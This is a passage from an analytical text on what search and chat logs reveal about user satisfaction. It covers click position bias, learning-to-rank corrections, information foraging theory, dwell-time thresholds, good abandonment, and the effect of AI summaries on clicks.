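The Cornell figures suggest that a result's attractiveness differs between rank 1 and rank 2 even once someone has seen it, contrary to the examination model. With the normal and swapped groups pooled, moving from second place to first raised the click rate of the snippet the judges preferred from 23% to 56%, a factor of 2.4. The same move raised the rate of the snippet they liked less from 6% to 34%, a factor of more than 5.

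The counts are small, and a weak result in second place also loses clicks because a stronger one is above it. But if the pattern is real, no single number will correct both snippets properly. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) observes that most methods still combine every influence on clicking into one number, which makes it hard to correct for position and trust together.

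Clicking habits also vary with query intent. Sun, Kolacinski and Loparo (2020), in *Eliminating Search Intent Bias in Learning to Rank*, sorted queries from the search engines AOL and Sogou into Broder's three classes and marked which result was the target of each search. For navigational queries, more than 90% of people clicked the target when it ranked first or second. For informational queries, fewer than 20% clicked the target when it ranked below second. People who want a particular site seem willing to look further down for it.

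This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers defined a navigational query as one with a single perfect site, and accepted that an informational query typically has several excellent ones. Someone who skipped the "target" of an informational search may have found another page that was just as good. Even so, a viewing probability averaged over all searches is likely to be wrong for many of them. Correcting for intent would also be difficult, because intent is hard to judge from a query.

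*Addressing Personalized Bias for Unbiased Learning to Rank* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lets the correction vary between users, and *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation* (2025) lets it vary between queries. Each refinement splits the data into smaller groups, which makes the estimates noisier unless the model can share information between groups.

No refinement helps with results that people never had a chance to see. The viewing probability cancels out only if it is above zero, since we can't divide by zero. If the best page on knee pain for older beginners sits at rank 400, it will get no clicks, and the log will contain no evidence about its quality. The ranking can then keep the page hidden, in a feedback loop that also affects recommendations.

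### The test on Baidu's searches

Researchers have mostly tested these corrections on simulated clicks, which follow whatever model of behaviour the researchers choose. A public dataset from the Chinese search engine Baidu allows a more realistic test. It contains over 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022, as well as expert ratings, from 0 to 4, of results for about 7,000 queries. In the paper that introduced the dataset, none of the four standard corrections tested clearly outperformed a model trained on raw clicks.

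Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, suspected flaws in the original experiments, partly because a random ordering of the test pages scored higher than every published model. They cleaned the data, built better models and tested six corrections on about 1.8 million training sessions. Position bias was strong, and four ways of estimating it gave similar results.

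All the corrections that predict clicks directly predicted them better than an uncorrected model did. But they didn't reliably produce rankings closer to the experts' ratings, and any gains were small compared with the effect of other design choices. When the researchers trained language models from scratch, some corrections made the rankings much worse, and the best model used no correction. BM25, a standard formula that scores pages by how well their words match the query, ranked the test pages better than every smaller model that the researchers trained on clicks. Giving such a model BM25's score as an input and training it on clicks produced worse rankings than using the score alone.

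One possible reason is that users and experts want different things. If so, the experts aren't necessarily right, since they also have to guess what the searcher meant. Another possible reason is that the model was tested on different kinds of pages from those it was trained on. The clicks came from the top ten results, while the experts rated pages from among the top 1,000 candidates, many of them presumably much less relevant. A model trained only on fairly relevant pages may fail to rank irrelevant ones low.

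A follow-up at least partly supports the second explanation. In *Can LLM Annotations Replace User Clicks for Learning to Rank?*, Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on clicks from Sogou and Baidu with models trained on relevance labels from a language model. The click-trained models were worse at telling relevant pages from irrelevant ones, and improved when the researchers added irrelevant pages to their training data. The evidence is preliminary because it rests on ten pages that people checked by hand.

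The same study again found that correcting for position alone had almost no effect. On the Sogou data, the corrected model scored 0.866 and the uncorrected one 0.867, where 1 means that the first ten results are in the best possible order according to human ratings. Methods that also corrected for the tendency of good pages to already be at the top did slightly better on most measures.

However, the clicks did contain something that the language model's labels lacked. The next table uses the same scale for the Baidu data.

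| How common the query is | Model trained on clicks | Model trained on language model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 0.627 | 0.620 |
| Middle | 0.638 | 0.654 |
| Rare | 0.571 | 0.621 |

For frequent queries, training on clicks worked slightly but significantly better. Yu, Bi and colleagues explain that search engines already find many pages that match a common query, so the pages differ in quality and authority instead. People take these into account when they click, but a language model that only reads the text may miss them. Rare queries get too few clicks to learn much from. Training on both sources gave better rankings at every level of frequency. These comparisons use human raters' labels, so they don't measure whether the searchers got what they needed.

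### Attractive and useful results

If the viewing probabilities were perfect, dividing click rates by them would give the share of people who open a page after seeing its snippet. That would be a good estimate of how attractive the snippet is, but the page might still be useless. The runner in the knee-pain example clicked result 1 and got a clinic's booking page. No correction for position would remove that click, because the runner saw the snippet and liked it.

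*The Anatomy of Relevance* (Chuklin and de Rijke, 2015) proposes judging snippets and pages separately. One measure it discusses multiplies the probability of a click on each result by the relevance of the page, then sums the products. Suppose half of the people who search for knee pain click "Cure knee pain in three minutes", and the page has a relevance of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That page contributes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to the total. A page with a dull title that 20% of people click, and a relevance of 0.8, contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. This measure therefore favours the second page, whereas a ranking based on corrected clicks would favour the first if its title is more attractive.

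In the Cornell study, a promising snippet usually led to a relevant page. Preferences inferred from skipped results matched the judges' ranking of snippets 83.1% of the time in the second phase, and their ranking of the pages 78.2% of the time. But the students were looking up facts and addresses, and a snippet can show fairly clearly whether a page has that kind of answer. The judges also knew the exact question each student had to answer. Someone rating pages for the query "knee pain running" wouldn't know that the runner needs an answer before Sunday.

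## Time spent on a page and the decision to move on

People click on a result because of its snippet, but they see the page itself before deciding whether to stay. Search engineers often count a click as satisfied if the person stays for at least 30 seconds. That rule correctly classifies the runner's 20 seconds on result 1 as a failure and the four minutes on result 3 as a success.

People also leave useful pages. They may already have what they came for, or the next page may be so easy to reach that it isn't worth finishing this one.

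### When it pays to leave

Information foraging theory compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. *Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999) divides the theory into three models. The scent model covers how people judge a source before opening it, using cues (information scent) such as a link's wording or a snippet. The patch model covers how long people stay with a cluster of information, or patch, such as a page, a website or a list of results. The diet model covers which sources are worth opening.

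The patch model uses a result from biology, Charnov's marginal value theorem. A bird eats the easiest berries on a bush first, so it eats more slowly the longer it stays. It does best to leave when its eating rate drops to the average it can achieve across all bushes, counting the time spent flying between them.

For web pages, let g(t) be the useful information a person has gained after t seconds on a page, and let b be the number of seconds needed to reach the next page. If all pages are alike, the average gain per second is

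R(t) = g(t) / (b + t)

The best leaving time is where R(t) is highest, so its slope there is zero. That happens when

g'(t) × (b + t) − g(t) = 0

which rearranges to

g'(t) = g(t) / (b + t)

The left side is the rate at which the page is still providing information, and the right side is the average rate, including travel time. As long as the left side is larger, another second on the page raises the average.

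Suppose g(t) = k√t, where k is higher for more useful pages. The person then learns as much in the first 10 seconds as in the next 30. Since g'(t) = k / (2√t), the rule becomes

k / (2√t) = k√t / (b + t)

Cross-multiplying and cancelling k gives b + t = 2t, so t = b. The best amount of time to spend on a page equals the time needed to reach the next one, no matter how useful the pages are.

| | Next page takes 30 seconds to reach | Next page takes 5 seconds to reach |
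|---|---|---|
| Best time on each page | 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Pages read in an hour | 60 | 360 |
| Gain from each page | 5.5k | 2.2k |
| Gain in an hour | 329k | 805k |

When the next page becomes quicker to reach, the person leaves each page sooner and gets less from it, but gets more than twice as much per hour. The 30-second rule would reclassify every visit from satisfied to dissatisfied, although the pages are the same and the person is better off. If every page became twice as useful, dwell times wouldn't change.

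The exact result t = b depends on the square root, but k cancels for any curve that it simply multiplies.

Dwell time can still show which pages are better. Suppose half the pages have k = 1 and half have k = 2, and a person can't tell which kind a page is until they open it. The best strategy is to leave a page of either kind when its rate falls to the overall average, which means staying four times as long on the better pages. If the next page takes 30 seconds to reach, the best times are 12 and 48 seconds, and a 30-second threshold separates the two kinds. If the next page takes 5 seconds to reach, the best times are 2 and 8 seconds, and both fall below the threshold. It is therefore safer to compare dwell times on pages that are equally easy to leave than to apply one threshold everywhere.

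All this assumes that a page becomes less rewarding as the person reads on. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) discusses a program that sorted documents into clusters. When the relevant titles were scattered randomly through a cluster, a reader would find them at a steady rate and have no reason to leave a good cluster halfway. If the most relevant titles came first, the later ones would be less rewarding, and the best amount of time to spend in the cluster would fall. A search company that improved its ranking could therefore see people spend less time on its results.

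### Do people follow the scent?

*Information Farming*, a 2026 paper on how people use information, credits foraging theory and a related account of search with explaining many kinds of behaviour, from web browsing to professional research. Detailed tests have given more mixed results.

The best-known computer model based on the theory is SNIF-ACT, which Fu and Pirolli (2007), in *SNIF-ACT*, built to simulate people following links. The model calculates the scent of a link by comparing its words with the words of the person's goal:

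scent = sum of W(j) × S(j, i) over all link words j and goal words i

S(j, i) is high when words j and i often occur near each other in a large collection of text, and W(j) is the attention paid to link word j. A link containing "patient" and "dose" can therefore have a strong scent for someone seeking "medical treatments for cancer", even though it shares no words with that goal.

In the first version of the model, people read every link on a page before choosing one. Fu and Pirolli compared it with 91 link choices from eight searches by four people. People chose the link with the strongest scent 19 times and the second strongest 15 times, but the first link on the page only twice. The average scent also fell just before people left a site, as the theory predicts, but with so few departures the drop could easily have been chance (p = 0.56).

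In the second version, the simulated user reads links one at a time and can click one that seems good enough without reading the rest. The user is more likely to go back as the average scent of the links read so far falls below that of earlier pages. Fu and Pirolli tested this version against the choices of 74 people answering set questions on either Yahoo's help site or the internal website of PARC, a research centre. The table shows R², the share of the variation in people's choices that each model accounted for.

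| Behaviour and model | Yahoo help site | PARC site |
|---|---|---|
| Link choice, second version | 0.91 | 0.69 |
| Link choice, first version | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Link choice, model based on position | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Going back, second version | 0.80 | 0.73 |

These are good fits, though the researchers made the task easier by dropping the 30% of pages people visited least. They also returned the model to the person's actual path whenever it chose a different link. The results for going back are about how often people left each page, so they don't test whether people stayed for as many seconds as they should under the leaving rule.

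The SNIF-ACT researchers also knew each person's goal, because they had set the questions. They could give the model that goal and test how well it predicted the clicks. An analyst at a search company has to guess the goal from the logged clicks.

In *Using Information Scent and Need for Cognition to Understand Online Search Behavior*, Wu, Kelly and Sud (2014) tested scent more directly by controlling the search results people saw. They asked university staff to research open-ended questions on what appeared to be an experimental search engine. For the first three queries in each task, it returned prepared results whatever the person typed. The 47 people in the analysis spent an average of 62 seconds on a set of results when the first page had one relevant result, 102 seconds when it had three, and 128 seconds when it had five. They also clicked nothing far more often when only one result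 was relevant. This fits the prediction that people stay longer in a richer patch.

### Making pages slower to reach

The leaving rule also predicts that people will stay longer on a page if the next one takes longer to load. *Loading… loading… The influence of download time on information search* (Smith, Ralph and colleagues, 2019) reports that an experiment by Dennis and Taylor (2006) supports this. People whose pages took 7 seconds to load spent longer on each page and switched pages less often than people whose pages loaded in half a second.

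Maxwell and Azzopardi (2014), in *Stuck in traffic*, got mixed results with 48 students in four groups. Students who waited longer for documents to load spent more time reading them only if they also had to wait for their search results. The researchers concluded that the theory needed refining. But with about a dozen students per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so it is weak evidence that slow documents alone make no difference.

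Smith and colleagues gave about 100 students five minutes to watch as much as they could of six short videos, which they couldn't preview. Each video took 0, 2 or 30 seconds to load. Students cancelled and avoided the slow videos more often. The effect was weaker in a second experiment, where the delays were more alike, at 5, 15 and 30 seconds.

A student who cancelled a video while it was loading had seen none of it, so leaving early wasn't a judgement of its content. Conversely, if timing starts at the click, someone who waits 30 seconds for a page to load and leaves as soon as it appears will wrongly count as satisfied.

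### Stopping at "good enough"

A common objection to foraging theory is that real people don't maximise anything. They satisfice, the economist Herbert Simon's term for accepting the first option that is good enough. Pirolli and Card replied in their 1995 paper that satisficing can often be described as optimising with limited information and resources. That is reasonable, and the second version of SNIF-ACT did better than the first partly because it could select a link that was good enough rather than the best. But the reply also makes the theory harder to test, because when someone leaves a page earlier or later than predicted, a defender can always propose another limit to explain it.

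The disagreement matters for anyone reading a log, because the two accounts can give dwell time opposite meanings. Suppose someone wants a fixed amount of information, G, and leaves as soon as they have it. With the same curve as before, they leave when k√t = G, so

t = (G / k)²

If one page is twice as useful as another, a satisficer, who stops once they have enough, spends a quarter as long on it. A forager moving among pages of mixed quality would spend four times as long on it. The time needed to reach the next page doesn't affect the satisficer, unless it leads them to give up early.

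Both patterns probably occur. The journalist in the knee-pain example may behave like a forager and stay on a page as long as it keeps providing good quotes. The runner wants one answer, and if it had been in the first line of result 3, the visit might have lasted ten seconds instead of four minutes.

The experiment by Wu and colleagues also found evidence of satisficing. When the first page had five relevant results, people ended the task there after 28% of queries, compared with 1% when it had one. In interviews, some said they stopped once they had found arguments on both sides or felt ready to discuss the subject. A couple had decided in advance how many relevant documents they needed, such as three or four. People who stop once they have enough would also spend longer on a page with more relevant results, up to that point, so the rise from 62 to 128 seconds doesn't settle which account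 is right.

People can also feel they have enough information when they don't. Wu and colleagues cite a study by Dostert and Kelly in which people stopped because they believed they had found most of the relevant information, but they had found between 51% and 60% of it.

### The 30-second rule

The 30-second rule has some support from searchers' explicit feedback. Kim, Hassan and colleagues (2014), in *Modeling Dwell Time to Predict Click-level Satisfaction*, trace it to a study by Fox and colleagues, who collected searchers' ratings through a browser plug-in. The ratings correlated strongly with behaviour, including time spent on clicked pages. *A Term-Based Methodology for Query Reformulation Understanding* (2016) credits the threshold to White and Drucker. In that paper's data, people spent an average of 35.3 seconds on a clicked page, which is close to the threshold.

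Kim and colleagues give two examples that the rule gets wrong. A person who searched for "abdominal aortic aneurysm" spent 55 seconds on a difficult medical page and was dissatisfied. Someone who wanted to know what to serve with chicken parm was satisfied after 19 seconds on an easy page.

To see how common such cases were, the researchers took 104,000 clicks from a commercial search engine, half labelled satisfied and half dissatisfied, and plotted each group's dwell times for different kinds of page.

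| Kind of page | Time above which satisfied clicks were more common |
|---|---|
| Easy to read | about 160 seconds |
| Moderately difficult | about 175 seconds |
| Difficult | more than 200 seconds |
| Computer companies, when the person wanted technical help | about 210 seconds |

On easy pages, people were most likely to be dissatisfied with the shortest visits. On difficult pages, unsatisfying visits most often lasted a little over 50 seconds, presumably because people needed that long to find that the page didn't help or that they couldn't follow it. The 30-second rule would count a typical unsatisfying visit to a difficult page as a success.

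Replacing 30 seconds with 200 would be a mistake, however, because no one had asked these searchers whether they were satisfied. The researchers labelled a click dissatisfied if the person then reformulated the query and satisfied otherwise, a method they acknowledged was crude. In the knee-pain log, the runner searches for "runner's knee exercises" right after clicking result 3. A program would probably treat that search as a reformulation and label the click dissatisfied, even though the runner found the answer there and moved on to a related question.

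The even split between satisfied and dissatisfied clicks also pushes the thresholds up. In a separate sample, human judges rated 82.8% of clicks as satisfied. Suppose a 40-second visit is twice as common among dissatisfied clicks as among satisfied ones. In balanced data, such a visit is twice as likely to be dissatisfied as satisfied. But 1,000 ordinary clicks include 828 satisfied and 172 dissatisfied ones, so the odds that the visit is satisfied are 828 to 344 (2 × 172), or a 71% chance. The best threshold therefore depends on how often people are satisfied overall, which is what the engineers were trying to measure.

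Kim and colleagues used these dwell-time curves, together with each page's topic and difficulty, to predict the human judges' ratings. This worked significantly better than using dwell time and standard predictors of search quality, which is good evidence that the same dwell time means different things on different pages. However, the judges, too, were guessing how satisfied someone else was.

Other studies also suggest that dwell time depends partly on topic. *The Role of the Task Topic in Web Search* (2018) gave people journalistic tasks, such as preparing an interview, and compared dwell times between topics within each kind of task. Ten of 24 comparisons showed a significant difference, when chance alone would produce about one. *Analysis of User Dwell Time by Category in News Application* (2019) found that the correlation between an article's length and its dwell time in a news app was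 at least 0.55 for politics and sport, but below 0.25 for technology. The author also checked articles with very short dwell times and judged that about two-thirds could still have satisfied their readers. This is one person's judgment, but it is plausible for news, where a two-line report of who won a mayoral election takes seconds to read.

Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. *Analysis of Short Dwell Time in Relation to User Interest* (2020) describes one study that treated more than 52 seconds spent on a news article as a sign that the reader liked it, which improved its estimates of people's preferences. Another study used dwell time to predict which documents were useful, and at most 61.9% of the documents it picked out were useful.

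Time spent also varies from person to person. Wu and colleagues gave their participants a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking. When five results were relevant, their statistical model predicted that people near the bottom of the scale would spend 149 seconds on a set of results, and people near the top 102 seconds. *Personalized Models of Search Satisfaction* found that satisfied searchers behave in different ways, and that models fitted to individuals or groups predicted satisfaction better than one model for everyone. A company needs a fairly long history of someone's searches to fit such a model, so it will work worst for new users.

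Some pages have no recorded dwell time. If a page answers the question and ends the search, the log may contain no further action for hours. The shoe advertisement in the knee-pain log also has no recorded dwell time, so we can't tell whether the person bought a pair or closed the page at once.

### Moving on from an AI answer

An AI assistant changes how much effort it takes to find information and how many pages a person has to read. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) describes an earlier study by Capra and Arguello, in which students could use AI chat alongside web search. The students used the chat to get overviews and quick answers without a series of smaller searches. They generally distrusted it but often acted on its answers anyway, for example by copying them or using them in a web search.

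Foraging theory plausibly explains why people start with an assistant. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) studied blind people who could seek help with technical problems from AI tools or accessibility forums. On the forums, vague link labels and quoted text mixed in with replies made it hard to tell where the useful information was. AI tools took less effort and at first had a stronger scent, the theory's term for cues that useful information is nearby, but people switched to other sources when the answers were no longer worth the effort. Someone using a screen reader may spend many minutes on a forum page just finding the relevant reply, so a long visit can be a sign that the page is badly organised.

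Having an answer ready also seems to change how people evaluate information. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), people kept diaries while learning about a topic with either ChatGPT or Google. The Google group's diaries recorded 125 instances of assessing or filtering information, for example by credibility, compared with 43 for the ChatGPT group. The ChatGPT users may have trusted the answers too easily, but they also had less to filter, because ChatGPT gives one answer instead of a page of links. The diaries can't show how much each explanation contributed. ChatGPT users also tended to start with narrower, more personal questions instead of a general overview.

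If people treat each answer as a patch, b is the time it takes to write another message and wait for the reply. The leaving rule then predicts that people will spend less time reading each answer from a faster assistant, even if its answers are just as good. If a developer used reading time as a reward signal, a faster model could score lower because its users can get another answer sooner. A fair test would have to give both models the same response time, and even then a clearer answer could score lower because it took less time to read.

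## Leaving without a click

In the knee-pain log, no click follows the search for "runner's knee exercises", so the search counts as abandoned. Abandonment is good if the results page itself met the need and bad if it didn't. The same log entry is good abandonment for the son and the journalist, who got what they needed from the previews, and bad abandonment for the runner, who didn't.

Search companies long counted all abandonment, meaning searches that ended without a click, as failure. When a results page was little more than a list of links, people usually had to open one to get anything from it, so the absence of a click suggested that no result looked worth opening. Engineers therefore tried to lower the abandonment rate. That goal became harder to justify once results pages began to show weather forecasts, share prices and phone numbers, which people could read without clicking.

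Researchers also define abandonment in different ways. Abualsaud, in a thesis at the University of Waterloo, notes that the term often covers any query without a click, even if the person then rewords it and searches again. A narrower definition requires that the person also stop searching. Under that definition, the exercise query isn't abandoned, because a search for shoes follows 70 seconds later.

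### How many abandoned searches could be successes

In *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009), Li, Huffman and Tokuda of Google used the narrow definition. They sampled queries with no click or further query in the next 24 hours. The samples, taken from one week in autumn 2008, consisted of 400 computer queries and 400 phone queries each from the United States and Japan, and 1,000 of each type from China.

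Because the researchers couldn't ask the searchers what they had wanted, they judged from each query whether an ideal results page could meet the need behind it. They marked "1 USD in GBP" as a "yes" because an exchange rate fits on the page, and ruled out "free ringtones" because the person presumably wanted to download something. "Baby come back" was a "maybe" because a preview might show enough of the song's lyrics. The table gives the share of abandoned queries that were a "yes" or a "maybe".

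| Country | Phones | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 54.8% | 31.8% |
| China | 49.8% | 23.3% |
| Japan | 32.3% | 19.0% |

Li and colleagues call these figures upper bounds because they included doubtful cases and ignored what Google had shown. For example, they counted a search for the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport as potentially good even though the results page didn't give the fare. When they checked the results, the page clearly or possibly met the need in 56% of the potentially good searches on computers and 70% on phones. They suggest that phone users asked simpler questions and avoided opening pages, which was slow and awkward on the phones of 2008.

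The bounds aren't strict, because a judge can also miss a success. One of the researchers was watching a basketball game and searched for "iupui", the name of one of the teams, to find out which university it was. He read the university's full name on the results page and stopped. The researchers would have assumed he wanted the university's website and classed the abandonment as bad. The 24-hour rule, by contrast, leaves out people who disliked the results and immediately tried again, so the potential for good abandonment would probably be lower among all queries without a click.

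*Leaving So Soon?* (2012), a study of why people abandon searches, avoided some of this guesswork by asking searchers for their reasons as they left. It found that one abandonment in five had nothing to do with satisfaction. According to Abualsaud, the study attributed 41% to dissatisfaction, which leaves roughly 40% in which people had what they needed.

People can also find a result useful without clicking it. In *Why Don't You Click* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021), 18 students saw search results one at a time and later rated how useful each had been. They rated 47% of the results they didn't click "not useful at all", but the next most common rating was "very useful", at 24%. The researchers had picked searches that were likely to need no clicks, so the 24% figure would probably be lower for ordinary searches.

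### Touching and scrolling

A search engine can still record what people do with a results page when they don't click. Williams, Kiseleva and colleagues, in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search* (2016), asked 60 people to answer five questions on a phone, such as the hair colour of their favourite celebrity, and to rate their satisfaction after each one. The researchers logged swipes and what was on the screen at each moment. To estimate how long someone spent reading an answer box, they divided the time according to area:

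reading time = sum over screen positions of (seconds at that position × share of the screen the answer filled)

If an answer fills half the screen for ten seconds, it gets five seconds of reading time.

The total time people spent on the results page was not significantly related to their satisfaction. People who swiped more were less satisfied, as were people who had more of the ordinary results in view. People who spent longer on an answer box, relative to its size, were more satisfied. None of these correlations was stronger than 0.3, so the researchers trained a classifier to combine these measures with information about the query and session.

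| Method | Accuracy on 461 abandoned queries |
|---|---|
| Call every abandonment bad | 68% |
| Touch and scrolling only | 70% |
| Query and session only | 73% |
| Everything combined | 75% |

Accuracy understates how useful the classifier is, because most of the abandonments were bad. Labelling them all bad would be right most of the time but miss every good one. The combined classifier caught 78% of the good abandonments and 74% of the bad ones, though part of this success comes from how the labels were made. People rated whole tasks, so when someone was satisfied, the researchers labelled the last query good and every earlier query bad. The classifier also used the person's next query as evidence, and whether there was a next query partly determined the label. The model that used only touch and scrolling data is less exposed to this problem, and it still caught 70% of each kind.

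Williams and colleagues also tested the method on 3,489 abandoned queries from the logs of a phone assistant. Accuracy fell to 68%, compared with 55% for calling every query bad. Crowd workers had labeled each query after looking at a screenshot and the queries before and after it. The first two workers to judge a query agreed 73% of the time, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may have been labeling mistakes.

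### Search pages with AI answers

An AI summary can give answers that wouldn't fit in a weather box or a two-line preview. Google places summaries called AI Overviews at the top of many results pages. More than 2 billion people see them, according to a Google figure quoted in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026).

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed 68,879 Google searches made in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had agreed to let an app track their browsing. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary.

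| What the person did next | Summary on the page | No summary |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | n/a |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

These differences don't show that summaries caused people to stop clicking. Google was more likely to summarise results for questions and long queries, and a question may need fewer clicks anyway. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues reanalysed Pew's data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026). The differences remained after they adjusted for the person and the form of the query, but they made no causal claim. Pew had to rerun the searches in April to see which ones produced a summary, so it probably misclassified some. It also counted a session as over if the person left the browser for five seconds, so checking a text message could end it.

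An experiment gives stronger evidence. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. Participants were assigned at random, and the extension removed AI Overviews for 374 of them and left Google unchanged for another 396. It moved the other results up to fill the gap, and over 95% of people in each group noticed no change or weren't sure. Among searches that triggered an Overview, 72% ended without a click to an outside website when people saw the Overview, compared with 54% when the extension hid it. The groups did not differ significantly on searches that didn't trigger one. In a later summary, Agarwal and Sen put the relative increase in searches without a click at 34.5%.

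Counting every search without a click as a failure would mean that Overviews raised the failure rate from 54% to 72%. If the extra abandonments were all good, Overviews instead saved people a visit to another site in 18% of these searches. A survey afterwards gave little support to either view, since both groups found it about equally easy to find information and rated the results about equally good. However, participants answered only one set of questions about two weeks of searching, and fewer than half of the searches triggered an Overview, so the survey could have missed a small benefit or harm. It also couldn't detect wrong answers that people had believed.

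Searches without clicks were common before AI summaries. Ye and colleagues cite an estimate that nearly 65% of Google searches in 2020 ended without a click. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports up to 68% for the United States in the first four months of 2026, based on an analysis by the research firm SparkToro. These totals combine good abandonment, bad abandonment and searches by people who changed their minds, so they can't show whether search is getting better or worse.

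AI summaries also make clicks harder to interpret. If someone reads a summary about knee pain and then spends two minutes on a clinic's page, the summary may have left out what they needed, or it may have made them curious about something else. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine in which the searcher had rated the AI summary from 1 to 5 in a pop-up. Scores from a fixed rule based on clicks and reworded queries had a correlation of only 0.18 with the ratings, and a rule based on dwell time reached 0.29. A language model trained to interpret each action in light of the query, the summary and the page the person opened reached 0.46, but its predictions were still off by an average of 1.08 points on the five-point scale.

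### Microsoft's measure of success

Search companies test changes by showing the old version to some users and the new one to others. They need a measure that counts good abandonments as successes. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Microsoft developed. Trained judges studied logs and video recordings of complete search sessions and labelled 6,904 queries as successful or unsuccessful.

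| | Successful | Unsuccessful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 4,684 (93.5%) | 325 (6.5%) | 5,009 |
| Abandoned | 1,008 (53.2%) | 887 (46.8%) | 1,895 |
| All | 5,692 (82.4%) | 1,212 (17.6%) | 6,904 |

The rule "a click means success, and no click means failure" misclassifies 1,333 of these queries, or 19.3%. It counts 325 failures as successes and 1,008 successes as failures. Calling every query successful, regardless of clicks, would produce fewer errors (1,212) but miss every failure.

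The percentages don't describe Microsoft's ordinary traffic. The researchers included more phone sessions and more sessions with several queries because these are harder to interpret. Phone searches probably raise the share of good abandonments, while long sessions may lower it, so the true share could be above or below 53.2%. The judges also inferred success from video without asking the searchers, so someone who read a wrong date in an AI answer and left would probably look successful.

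Microsoft can't have people watch every session, so it trained models to predict the judges' labels from logged behaviour. An abandoned query looks successful if the person spent some time on the results page, didn't scroll down at once or scan far, and didn't type a new query that suggested they were struggling. A session's score is the average of the predictions for its queries, so a session with two predicted successes out of three scores 0.67.

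Hwang and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model identifies correctly. Guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.75 on all queries and 0.68 on abandoned ones, where Microsoft's earlier rule had scored 0.45. The model can distinguish good abandonment from bad, but it still misclassifies about a third of cases. Like the model, the judges used scrolling, time and reworded queries, so the score partly reflects assumptions they share with the model.

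The simple click rule scores slightly higher than the model on the same measure, with a balanced accuracy of 0.78 compared with 0.75. It correctly identifies 4,684 of the 5,692 successes (82%) and 887 of the 1,212 failures (73%). Hwang and colleagues don't treat the rule as a fair competitor because it gives every abandoned query the same label. This is a serious weakness when testing changes. Suppose that in 1,000 searches, 600 people find what they need by clicking and 200 find it on the results page. If a new ranking changes these numbers to 650 and 150, successful clicks rise by 8%, but the number of satisfied people is still 800.

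Two of Microsoft's experiments had similar results. In one, a new ranking model improved the click measures, but the number of predicted good abandonments fell, and the combined measure did not improve significantly. In the other, engineers changed the weights in a ranking formula. An older click measure got worse, but predicted good abandonment rose, and longer-term use of the search engine didn't contradict this improvement. Based on clicks alone, Microsoft might have released the first change and rejected the second, but it decided to investigate both further.

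Neither case shows that the new measure was right, because nobody knew how many searchers had succeeded. Microsoft also compared it with the number of sessions per user, on the assumption that people return more often to a search engine that works for them. In 12 experiments where sessions per user had changed significantly, the new measure moved the same way in seven, moved the opposite way in one and showed no significant change in four. Agreement was highest in experiments that changed ranking or presentation, at six out of seven. Across about 4,000 other experiments, the new measure detected significant changes about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user did. That lets Microsoft run smaller tests, but a measure can also pick up changes in scrolling that have nothing to do with success.

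### When a chat goes quiet

A conversation with an AI assistant usually has no list of results to click, and many users simply stop writing when they are done. Developers interpret this silence in opposite ways. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that searches records of conversations with AI agents for dissatisfied users. The system treats an abrupt ending as a high-confidence sign of dissatisfaction and gives it the same weight as a thumbs-down.

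Intercom, a company that sells an AI agent for customer service, counts a customer's silence as a success. According to Intercom's *Autonomous Resolution*, a resolution is "soft" when the customer leaves without asking for more help, while a "hard" one usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a thread on Intercom's forum, an employee explained that the company bills for a resolution when the user gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help.

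How much a developer can learn from a silent exit depends on how much more often satisfied users leave silently than dissatisfied users do. Suppose 70 of 100 users are satisfied, and 80% of the satisfied users and 60% of the dissatisfied users leave silently. The silent group then has 56 satisfied and 18 dissatisfied users, so the chance that a silent user is satisfied is 56 out of 74, or 76%. This is only slightly higher than the 70% the developer could have assumed before the chat ended.

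Satisfied users may not write again because they have gone off to use the answer. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations in which people asked an assistant for shopping advice. Only 18 contained a relevant follow-up message. None of those users reported buying anything, committed to a purchase or gave up on it, although one rejected the suggested accommodation as too expensive and too far away. According to the study, this is "not a measured 0% conversion rate". Someone who took the advice would have placed the order on a shop's website, and the chat log wouldn't include it.

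Other users give up. After three useless replies, a customer may phone the company instead, and the messages will stop just as they do after a successful chat. A participant on Intercom's forum raised this problem in *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026). Intercom stops counting a conversation as resolved if the customer reopens it, but it may never link a phone call or an email to that conversation. The post is a question with no figures, so it shows only how such failures could go uncounted.

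A chat can also stop because the doorbell rang or the user's train arrived. The best available evidence comes from search, where one in five abandonments had nothing to do with satisfaction. The share could be quite different for chats, since people can leave a conversation open for days and come back to it. If they never come back, the log doesn't show whether they were interrupted or stopped for another reason.

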